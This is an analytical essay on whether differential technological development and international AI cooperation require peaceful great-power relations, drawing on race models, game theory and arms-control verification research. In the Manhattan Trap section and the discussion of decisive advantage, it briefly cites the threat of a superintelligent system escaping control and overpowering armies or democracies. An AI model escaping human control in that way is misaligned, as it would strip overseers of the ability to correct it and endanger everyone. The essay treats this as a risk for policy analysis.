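# Whether differential technological development and international AI cooperation depend on a peaceful geopolitical climate

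## The strategies and the claim that they need peace

Differential technological development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangerous ones they guard against. For example, a vaccine would come before an engineered virus, and a reliable way of controlling AI systems would come before systems powerful enough to need it. This is one of three strategies that depend on people coordinating to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The other two are cooperation between states, above all the United States and China, and cooperation between AI companies and their own governments.

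Advocates of these strategies often assume that they work best, or work only, when the great powers get along. That assumption conflates three claims. The first is that peace is necessary, meaning that hostile states cannot cooperate on AI. The second is that peace helps but is not necessary. The third is that peace and cooperation share a cause, such as a new leader or a scare that sobers both sides, in which case working for peace would be the wrong way to get cooperation. Which claim is true could also differ between strategies, so it matters what each one requires people to do.

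### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could go extinct or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom argued that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, no ban on a commercially valuable technology will be completely effective, and that with some technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could end humanity. Bostrom thought people could still affect how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, and therefore advised them to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

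Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) restates this as a principle, which Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, includes in an outline of the book's arguments. The newer wording replaces "implementation" with "development". This is a bigger demand than it looks, because a government can delay the use of a finished technology without holding back anyone's research.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a general tool of innovation policy. The published version, Sandbrink et al. (2024), *Risk-sensitive innovation*, drops the name. Sandberg, a co-author, gives their formula in a later chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." Sandbrink and colleagues present this as one perspective among several, not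 a substitute for other ways of governing technology. It requires foreseeing what a technology will do and changing when it arrives, and they conclude only that both are "sometimes viable". Foresight is probably the weaker of the two abilities. Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, wants researchers to draw up a "tech tree" that would locate dangerous technologies in advance, but this is still only a proposal.

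A protective technology makes another technology safer, defends against it or replaces it. The definitions come from *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a summary that Sandbrink's group wrote for an online forum. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that began to reduce the risk of misuse of American nuclear weapons in the 1960s. He adds in a footnote that the military resented the locks and may have set the codes to a row of zeros, in which case the locks existed for years before they protected anyone. A defensive technology lowers the risk without changing the dangerous technology, as encryption that quantum computers cannot break does. A substitute technology provides the same benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. For AI, the obvious protective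 technology is a method of making powerful systems reliably safe, and Sandberg thinks it is very clear that the method should come before the systems.

### Why order matters more than prohibition

Part of the case for trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, rather than banning some of them, is the technology completion conjecture. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) states that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops. The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular devices. If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, general progress will sooner or later open an indirect one or make the direct one so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. The conjecture could be false, since some capability might stay out of reach however long people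 tried, or everyone might keep choosing not to build something they could.

If prohibiting a technology only delays it, people can still choose when it arrives and what is already in place when it does. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) concludes that protective technology should come before the destructive technology it protects against. Failing that, the gap should be short, so that other countermeasures (or luck) can carry people across it. If defenders gain a capability first, their head start is the time until attackers gain a comparable one. Sandberg suggests that nothing obvious required long sea voyages to come before vaccines, and that if vaccines had come first, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics.

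Bans can still be useful. Sandberg reviewed past attempts and found that none was completely effective, but some did well. Bans tend to work where the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, where few people want it, and where one body decides and enforces. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them on a battlefield. The American attempt to contain strong encryption in the 1990s failed, largely because code is easy to copy. Some parts of AI would be easier to ban than others. Training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, but an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is about as easy to copy as encryption was. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, and compares them to house locks, which are worth fitting even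 though they won't stop a determined burglar.

Bostrom concedes that if a destructive technology permanently keeps its advantage over the protective one, even once both are mature, developing the protective one first only delays the danger.

### Two levers, and who has to agree

Anyone who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive can speed up the protective one or delay the dangerous one. The two options differ considerably in how many people must cooperate. Suppose that $n$ actors judge independently whether to go ahead with a project that is in fact harmful, and that each has a probability $p$ of wrongly deciding to do it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 5%, that is about 10% for two actors and 64% for twenty. Delay therefore requires every actor to hold back, and becomes less stable as the number of actors grows. When the project is beneficial,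 having more actors helps. If each of ten funders has only a 20% chance of seeing that some protective technology deserves money, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89%. Sandberg prefers acceleration because of this argument (the numbers here are only illustrations). *Beyond Defensive Technology* lists "def/acc", a later offshoot in the same spirit, among the existing theories of defensive technology.

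The formula assumes honest mistakes by people who want the same thing. With only two superpowers, $n$ is small, so error is not the main worry. Both may understand the danger and still go ahead because of each other. This is a problem for proposals like the one the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, made in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, until 2040. A country that slows down alone has to consider what its rival will do in the meantime.

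Speeding up protective technology mostly avoids this problem, but Nielsen points out that people disagree about what counts as protective. Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield was ostensibly defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. They also thought it might provoke the Soviet Union into acting rashly. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Sandberg accepts that the whole approach fails where the parties see their situation as zero-sum.

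The idea of differential technological development took rivalry into account from the start. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* treats technologies that help offence and defence equally as neutral, except in the hands of "countries we identify as responsible", where they are an advantage because they widen the lead over potential enemies. If two rivals each considered themselves the responsible one, they could both follow that advice into a race. The paper calls peace and international cooperation "obviously worthy goals" in a separate remark about developments outside technology, but does not make them a precondition for differential technological development.

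### Cooperation between states, and between companies and governments

International cooperation on AI covers undertakings that have little in common. They are easiest to understand when ranked roughly by how much they require of states that distrust one another.

The least demanding form of cooperation is exchanging information, in which officials or scientists tell each other what they know about risks and how they test for them. Either side can stop whenever it likes. The second is an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI accident or misuse. A channel is easy to set up, but one government has to be willing to admit an embarrassing failure, and the other has to believe it. The third is joint safety research, in which scientists from both sides work on the same problems. This makes it hard to share what makes a model safe without sharing some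 of what makes it capable. Common standards go further because governments have to change what their own companies do, for example by requiring the same tests before release. The most demanding form is verified limits, such as a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word, and for AI that could mean letting a rival's inspectors near one's most valuable facilities.

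The level of cooperation worth seeking depends on the technology as well as on the politics. The policy researcher Miles Brundage made this point in criticizing Bostrom's chapter on collaboration, in comments that appear in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book. He argued that "AI" is too broad a category, and that the urgency of cooperating depends on what exactly people are building. The same guide reports Bostrom's view that states should start early, while nobody knows who would gain most from a deal, although hardly anybody thinks the matter important enough for one at that stage. Uncertainty about who is ahead may therefore help states cooperate even when they are not on friendly terms.

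Lab-government cooperation is joint work between AI companies and their own government on testing, security, release decisions or the pace of development. It does not require another country's agreement, but a hostile climate can still affect it, because a government that fears a rival may want the companies both to tighten security and to develop AI faster.

### What a peaceful climate consists of

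The geopolitical climate is the state of relations between major powers, and it has four parts that can move separately.

The chance of war is the most obvious factor. A state that expects to fight within a few years will value a military advantage now over a safer technology later, so delaying risky technologies becomes the hardest strategy to sustain. A higher chance of war might also speed up some protective work, such as hardening networks, since defence ministries fund such work.

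Hostility is how bad each side thinks it would be if the other side won. Bostrom observes that a technology that made a first strike safe would be much less alarming between states that saw each other as Finland and Sweden do. Race models represent hostility as a number, often called "enmity". *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that it affects when the trailing state deploys a risky technology.

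Then there is what each side knows and believes about the other. Bostrom imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning that their bomb had a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would take ten more years. They would have wanted to wait. They would also have feared that Germany had an advanced project and that Hitler would not stop for a 1% risk, and they might well have gone ahead. The fear is enough to do this, whether or not the German project is anywhere near a bomb. States are in a trust dilemma when each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. Better information can get them out of it with no change in how they feel about each other. (It can also do harm, if what they learn is that the other side really is racing.)

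The last part is working channels, such as officials who know their counterparts, a staffed phone line, and scientists who can still get visas. An incident channel needs these and perhaps little else. Washington and Moscow had good channels for much of the Cold War despite being bitter enemies, while countries on decent terms can have none for AI.

### The argument that hostility makes AI riskier

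Brian Tomasik made the case for caring about these issues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, last updated 2016). He argues that governments will probably end up controlling the development of general AI, or at least working closely with the companies that develop it, because no competent military would leave something so powerful in private hands indefinitely. Governments could then overlook the risks or use AI for totalitarian ends, and international conflict makes both more likely. Hostile states are more willing to use AI as a weapon, and if the first to build it could take over the world, the contest to build it is "the ultimate arms race".

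In a technology race, competitors try to develop a technology first, and they skimp on safety because caution slows them down. *Superintelligence 28* corrects the simplest version of this model by pointing out that racers still take some precautions, since winning is not worth it if the world is wrecked. They take more risk than they would without rivals. Tomasik adds that the winner of a cold war would be less inclined to build an AI that gives weight to the other side's people. He concludes that cooperation is worth promoting, through means ranging from stronger treaties and better verification to trade, democracy and less nationalism. He notes that there would be no point in having the race if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won.

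Tomasik acknowledges weaknesses in his argument. Bostrom had argued that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replies that they would not share what they learned about building it either, which would slow everyone down, so the net effect is unclear. He suspects that direct technical research on safety does more good than promoting peace, which already has many supporters. He also worries that talking about an AI race might start one. He quotes sceptics, including John McGinnis, who held that international institutions cannot verify a ban on AI weapons.

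The first premise has held up only in part, since private companies still build the leading models in 2026. This weakens the argument only somewhat, because a government can press companies to hurry without owning them. The reasoning about risk seems sound, but it supports only the claim that hostility makes things worse, not the much stronger claim that nothing can be done until hostility ends. People have proposed several of the items on Tomasik's list, especially verification, specifically for states that do not trust each other.

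### Three rival hypotheses

Shared danger, rather than peace, may be what produces cooperation. On this view, states cooperate when they see that both will lose otherwise, almost regardless of how much they dislike each other. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability which came "sufficiently starkly into view" might scare states into extreme measures, and thinks that several spectacular warning shots would make the risk plain. If the hypothesis is right, agreements should follow frightening incidents whether or not relations are peaceful. But *Existential Risks* warns against waiting for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration might itself be an existential catastrophe. Seeing the danger may also not be enough, since the leaders of the imagined Manhattan Project see it and may go ahead anyway.

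Another candidate is a lead in strength. A state or coalition far enough ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety, and can offer others terms they would have strong reason to accept. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a coalition that first persuades reluctant countries to accept controls on a catastrophic technology, then presses them, and uses force as a last resort. According to *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the holders of superintelligence will have complete dominance over everyone else, which would make their terms very hard to refuse. If this hypothesis is right, cooperation should increase with the gap in capability and be lowest when rivals are evenly matched. However, a state that expects to be dominated has strong reason to cheat, sabotage or strike before that happens. It is also debatable whether submission under threat counts as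 cooperation.

The remaining candidate is verification. If each side can see that the other is holding back, neither needs to trust or like the other, and the trust dilemma goes away. Agreements should then appear where inspection is good and fail where it is poor, regardless of how friendly relations are. Sandberg counts trustworthy verification methods among the safety technologies. One country can develop them alone, so it can prepare now for an agreement that is currently politically impossible. But verification may only extend trust rather than replace it. The physicist Mark Gubrud, whom Tomasik quotes, writes that nations must first trust one another enough to permit intrusive inspection.

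### Which strategies need a rival's consent

The strategies differ most in whether a rival can block them by saying no.

| Strategy | Does it need a rival state's consent? | Who can start alone |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up protective technology | No | A company, a funder or a state |
| Delaying one's own dangerous technology | No, but the rival may overtake | A company or a state |
| Delaying a rival by denying it equipment | No | A state with a hold over a key supplier |
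| Delaying a technology everywhere | Yes, short of coercion | Nobody |
| Lab-government cooperation | No | A state and its companies |
| Exchanging information | Only if it is to be mutual | Anyone willing to publish |
| Warning of incidents | For a standing channel, yes; for a single warning, no | A state |
| Joint safety research | Yes, though allies can begin without the rival | Nobody |
| Common standards | Only if they are to bind the rival | A state, or a group of companies |
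| Verified limits | Yes | Nobody, though one state can build the tools |

Denying equipment differs from the other strategies because hostility motivates it. Nielsen gives the example of the United States pressing ASML, the Dutch firm with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, to restrict its sales to China. Such restrictions delay the other side without its consent, but they may also convince it that it is in a race.

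### What would count as evidence

The claim that peace is necessary is the easiest to refute. One clear case of states with hostile aims making and keeping an agreement would refute it, though only for agreements of that kind. A working hotline between two enemies, for example, does not show that enemies will let inspectors into their data centres. Supporting the claim would require many cases in which pairs of hostile states knew they stood to gain from cooperating and still failed to do so. A few failures prove little, since friendly states also fail to cooperate.

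The best evidence that peace helps would come from comparing the same states in warmer and colder years, with the danger, the balance of strength and the quality of inspection about equal. Simple counts of treaties are misleading because rivals have the most to sign treaties about, so hostile pairs can appear to cooperate the most. Finland and Sweden, for example, are not negotiating arms limits with each other. If an agreement came before relations improved, cooperation may have produced the peace. If both followed the same shock, and the link between them disappears after accounting for the shock, they share a cause. Showing that peace is irrelevant would require finding about as much cooperation at high hostility as at low, in enough cases to detect a real difference.

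The climate has to be measured separately from the agreements it is supposed to explain. Judging relations to be good because the two governments are signing agreements assumes the answer. Many agreements may also constrain very little. In a 1986 review of nuclear arms control that Tomasik quotes, Ted Greenwood found no agreement that had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to build. An agreement that forbids only what nobody was going to do is weak evidence on whether cooperation needs peace, however good or bad relations were when the parties signed it.

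## What models of technology races say about hostility

A race model is a set of assumptions about what competitors want and can do, used to calculate how much risk they will take. It can show exactly where hostility enters the argument, how much hostility does harm, and what could offset it, but it isn't evidence of how governments behave.

### When caution costs speed

Several later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ builds its AI first, so taking more care slows a team down. The winning team's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

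A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the level of hostility. At $e=0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of $e$ above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by $d$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the laggard can overtake only by going just below $s-d$, which gives it an expected payoff of about $s-d$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $(1-e)s$. Overtaking is worthwhile when

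$$s-d > (1-e)s, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \frac{d}{e}.$$

The leader therefore chooses $d/e$, or 1 if $d/e$ is larger than 1. This is as careful as it can be without tempting the laggard to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result with a sentence of explanation in place of the algebra, and the algebra bears them out. With a lead of 0.2, it gives these outcomes:

| Hostility | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
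|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |

In this model, hostility does no harm until it exceeds the lead. Two somewhat hostile states can race with perfect caution if one is far enough ahead, so the model doesn't support the claim that caution requires peace. Past that point, the risk rises quickly, and doubling hostility from 0.2 to 0.4 raises it from zero to 50%.

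The leader's expected payoff also drops, from 1 to 0.2, as hostility rises, even though it wins the race every time. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same hostility, but their derivation uses only the laggard's, because the laggard decides whether to gamble. A leader that wants to be able to act cautiously should therefore worry less about its own hostility than about how much the laggard fears its victory.

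### What rivals know about each other

The derivation assumes that both teams know how far apart they are. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. For two teams whose capabilities could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 1 |
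|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to cut corners on safety. Compared with each team knowing only its own strength, openness between rivals lowers the risk at moderate hostility and makes no difference at maximum hostility. If capability matters twice as much relative to corner-cutting (capability ranges from 0 to 2), openness raises the risk at maximum hostility from 33% to 42%.

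The model also assumes that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this by adding luck. If $k$ is a state's score, the first of two states wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)},$$

where $m$ is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small advantage turns into victory. A score advantage of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at $m=1$, 73% at $m=5$ and 98% at $m=20$. As $m$ grows without limit, the equations reduce to the older model, and Emery-Xu and colleagues recover $d/e$ for the leader, along with $(1-e)d/e$ for the laggard.

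Learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects. If the gap is wide, both sides relax, because the laggard has little chance and the leader has little to fear. If it is narrow, both cut corners. The calming effect is stronger when luck matters a lot, but the alarming effect can outweigh it when the race is highly decisive. In a simulation with hostility at 0.9, knowing the rival's capability becomes more dangerous than not knowing it once $m$ passes about 6.

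Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles without showing them, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had 4. Sputnik is the opposite case, a public demonstration between close competitors that started the space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit the theory, and both mostly involved faster building rather than worse safety. The cases are decent evidence that beliefs about the gap drive effort, but weak evidence about anything else.

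This complicates the idea that exchanging information is the easy, harmless first step in cooperation. Early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, $m$ is probably low and openness should help. Telling a close rival exactly how near one is to the finish could make the last stretch worse. (Telling it how one tests for accidents is a different matter, because that need not reveal who is ahead.)

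Low hostility isn't always enough to make a race safe either. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's tests can cause one. Each state then benefits less from its own caution and invests less in it. If the race is also very decisive, it can become about as dangerous as possible even when hostility is low.

### When safer technology raises the risk

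In these models, the only choice is how careful to be. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, each period a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. Knowledge grows at random, so a state that is behind may catch up.

In the model, making the powerful version safer can backfire, because a state that was holding back may decide that the technology is now safe enough to use. With hostility at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back. Above 20%, both can wait until the laggard catches up and then deploy only the weaker version. A research breakthrough that cut the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster.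 Once the danger is below about 17%, every further safety improvement lowers that overall chance.

The threshold depends on hostility. Bitter enemies deploy dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer does less to weaken their restraint, and safety research starts to reduce the overall risk while the technology is still quite dangerous. States on better terms are more cautious to begin with, so safer technology can erode their caution more. A partial advance in safety is therefore more reliably useful between enemies than between moderate rivals, which is the reverse of the usual worry about differential technological development. Even so, less hostility never raises the overall risk in the same model. The figures of 17% and 20% come from parameters chosen for illustration. Stafford and colleagues also consider only the least dangerous way each race could go, and they call their draft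 preliminary.

In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap between leader and laggard always makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues find that this holds only when hostility is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning. A laggard that is very hostile and able to win with inferior technology will deploy early, so the race would be safer if it caught up. The models differ because Stafford and colleagues allow for luck and timing, which can let such a laggard finish first without ever overtaking the leader in knowledge.

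Limited behavioural evidence supports the concern about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and elsewhere had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress but built up a risk that fell only on the player who chose it. People picked it more often when they were behind or after their opponent had picked it, and less often when they were ahead. The participants had no national grievance against each other, so falling behind can produce recklessness even with little or no hostility. However, these analyses were exploratory, and the game differs from a race between two governments, whose risks would fall on everyone.

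### Two games that differ by one number

Whether two states could both hold off from racing is a separate question, which depends on how each ranks four outcomes: both hold off, both race, it races alone, or it holds off alone. In the first table below, each cell gives state A's payoff and then state B's.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

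If A thinks B will restrain with probability $p$, restraint is worth $4p$ to A and racing is worth $3p+2(1-p)$, or $2+p$. Restraint is better for A when $4p>2+p$, which means $p$ is above 2/3. Mutual restraint is stable if both sides expect it, and the same is true of mutual racing. Game theorists also call this game a stag hunt.

Now let racing alone pay 5, perhaps because the winner gets to dominate the loser.

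| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now worth $2+3p$ to A, which exceeds the $4p$ from restraint for every possible $p$. In a single round, A has no reason to hold back even if it is certain that B will, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence belongs in the first table. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. But if it does, a rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it finishes, a system that escapes control could overpower any army, and whoever runs the project could overpower their own democracy. A state that cares most about survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs,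 mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraining alone 0. (The printed table matches their text only if the second number in each cell belongs to the row player.) With those numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side restrains exceeds 1/9. The worse a race looks compared with mutual restraint, the less trust a state needs, so Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect verification could be enough.

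Their example of a state that races anyway shows how hostility affects the decision to build. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds. Now suppose that China would be equally likely to lose control, and that Washington values a world where nobody builds superintelligence as highly as its own success. Washington then builds only if its hostility exceeds about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Below that level it waits, even though the technical risks are the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

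A harsher view is that the shared danger does not affect the decision to race at all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe harms both sides whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second, and only the fear of being second remains. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a similar result from a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which companies may keep racing even when they expect the prize to be worth less than nothing. They would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so they might as well try to win. This reasoning holds only if the rival will go ahead regardless. In the model UChicago Harris describes, a company that credibly commits to moving slowly gets its competitors to slow down too.

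Which table applies depends partly on the kind of hostility. Fear of the rival lowers the payoff from restraining alone. If that payoff falls from 0 to −4 in the trust dilemma, the required confidence rises from 2/3 to 6/7, which is harder to reach but not impossible. Ambition to dominate the rival raises the payoff from racing alone, and once that payoff exceeds 4, no amount of confidence is enough. Two states that fear each other can therefore hold back if each can be sure enough of the other, but two states that each want to dominate the other need some further reason to hold back.

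### Repeated play and the risk of war

The further reason might be the future. Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each restrains until the other races, then races forever. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, meaning how much a payoff next year is worth compared with the same payoff today. Cheating brings 5 this year and 2 in every later year, against 4 each year for restraint. Restraint is worthwhile when

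$$\frac{4}{1-\delta} \ge 5+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \frac13.$$

If war would end the arrangement and leave nothing of value afterwards, a yearly probability of war $w$ lowers the effective discount factor to $\delta(1-w)$. If cheating is detected within a year, a fairly patient state, with $\delta=0.9$, could hold back at a yearly war risk of up to 63%. If detection takes three years, the effective factor has to be at least 0.69, and the same state can tolerate a yearly war risk of only about 23%. The arrangement can survive a wide range of war risks or detection delays separately, but a much narrower range when they are combined.

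A more serious problem is that retaliation works only if the victim can still retaliate. If a single successful cheat wins everything, there are no later rounds, and the game is again a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

### Is winning decisive?

Much therefore depends on whether the first state to build very powerful AI could dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt it in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking.) Progress may come in steps, none of them large enough on its own to give a state dominance. A state at step 30 might dominate one at step 15, but not one at step 29. Catching up is often cheaper than leading, since a state that is behind can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's. It can also steal the leader's model. In 2025 AI companies generally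 reached only the second or third of five security levels, and stopping a top-priority operation by a major state requires the fifth. A state that thinks it is losing can also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

Proponents of racing can reasonably reply that AI that improves AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one before rivals catch up or steal the technology. The argument that the holders of superintelligence will have complete dominance relies on this kind of acceleration, and it gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that dominance requires the winner to stay in control of its systems, which is least likely during a sudden acceleration. This is a strong reason not to want to win that way, but it does less to show that nobody could, because an acceleration might be very dangerous and still, with some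 luck, give the winner a decisive advantage.

In their payoff tables, doubt that the prize is decisive weakens the case for racing, but it produces a trust dilemma only if cooperation is also feasible and valuable. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, lower the value of mutual racing because of the dangers, and then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the prize may not be decisive. Since mutual restraint is also worth 3, they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than restraint at that stage, and it is better if the rival races. Restraint becomes attractive only at the last step, when they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation.

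Hostility and the size of the prize are hard to separate. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that $e$ can be high because the states are bitter rivals, or because losing would be a disaster for any state. Even bitter rivals have little reason to neglect safety when they are racing to build a slightly better fighter jet. If AI turned out to be more like a fighter jet than an atomic bomb, $e$ would fall even if relations did not improve.

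The possibility of attack also undermines the result that a wide gap between competitors makes a race safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a laggard can only cut corners or lose, but a real one can also start a war. Katzke and Futerman reason that a state could race for a decisive advantage without much risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the technology, didn't know about the project, or thought they could still win. The last of these means a close race, which leaves no spare time for safety. A wide lead may therefore let the leader develop the technology more carefully but raise the risk of war.

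### Who is racing, and what safety costs

Every calculation so far treats a state as having a single set of beliefs. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* objects that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders see the same uncertainty differently, even within one government. Estimating the probability $p$ that the rival will show restraint therefore means guessing whose view will prevail within the rival's government.

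A bigger problem for the models is that private companies do most of the racing, several of them in the same country. With open information, maximum hostility and capabilities between 0 and 1, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 67% risk for two teams and 83% for five. UChicago Harris likewise reports that each additional company leads the others to shift resources from safety towards speed. Even perfect friendship between the United States and China would not end the commercial race, so a model with two national players probably exaggerates how much peace can achieve.

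The remaining assumption is that a unit of safety always costs a unit of speed. Let it cost $k$ units, so that the score is $c-ks$. The laggard then gives up only $d/k$ of safety to overtake for each $d$ of lead when $k$ is above 1, and more when it is below, and the leader's safety becomes

$$\min\left(1, \frac{d}{ke}\right).$$

In this model, halving the cost of safety has the same effect as halving hostility. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.4, it cuts the risk from 50% to zero. A state that cannot improve relations with its rival can therefore get the same benefit from research that lowers the cost of safety. The main reason for caution is Stafford and colleagues' result that states may use the improvement to deploy something more powerful.

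Safety can also become easier or harder to achieve during a race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few competitors, giving them more resources can improve safety, because they can put more into safety as well as into competing. Advocates of racing argue that better AI gives safety researchers more realistic systems to study and more capable assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Whether the assistants make up for the lost time is an empirical question that none of these models can settle.

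A leader can also bargain with a laggard. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. Each side keeps the bargain out of self-interest, without outside enforcement. When the rewards of being first are high, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between the two, so it depends on how far apart the rivals are as well as on how they get along.

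## How hostile states can still reach agreements, and what AI changes

Even when an agreement benefits both sides, each must be able to detect when the other breaks it. This is hard because whatever lets a rival check compliance may also help it win a war.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states seldom agree to arm less, when arming is expensive and both could often do better with a deal. Military budgets took about 2.2% of world output in 2016. They think the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, explains too little, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect it. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch cheating at once, and the rival would be no worse off than without a treaty. A deal would then be possible no matter how tempting cheating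 was or how hostile the two states' aims were.

An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A treaty therefore has to allow enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that it exposes a state to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

An invented example shows how this works. Two states are considering a treaty that would be worth 5 to each. A state that gets away with cheating gains 10. If inspectors catch it, it loses that gain and pays a penalty of 15. Inspection at level $m$ catches cheating with probability $m$, so cheating doesn't pay when

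$$10(1-m)-15m \le 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad m \ge 0.4.$$

Suppose each state loses $8m$ from exposure to inspectors. At $m=0.4$ the loss is 3.2, which is less than 5, so the treaty survives. If hostility raises the loss to $20m$, the same inspections lead to a loss of 8 and the treaty fails. Either better relations or better spying would save it. If each state's own satellites catch 30% of cheating, inspectors need to catch only about one in seven of the remaining cases to keep overall detection at 40%. The loss is then about 2.9, even at $20m$.

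The example simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model by treating exposure as a fixed loss. In their model, the inspecting state may decide it would rather use what it has learned to attack or arm than keep the deal. The other state foresees this and refuses the inspections.

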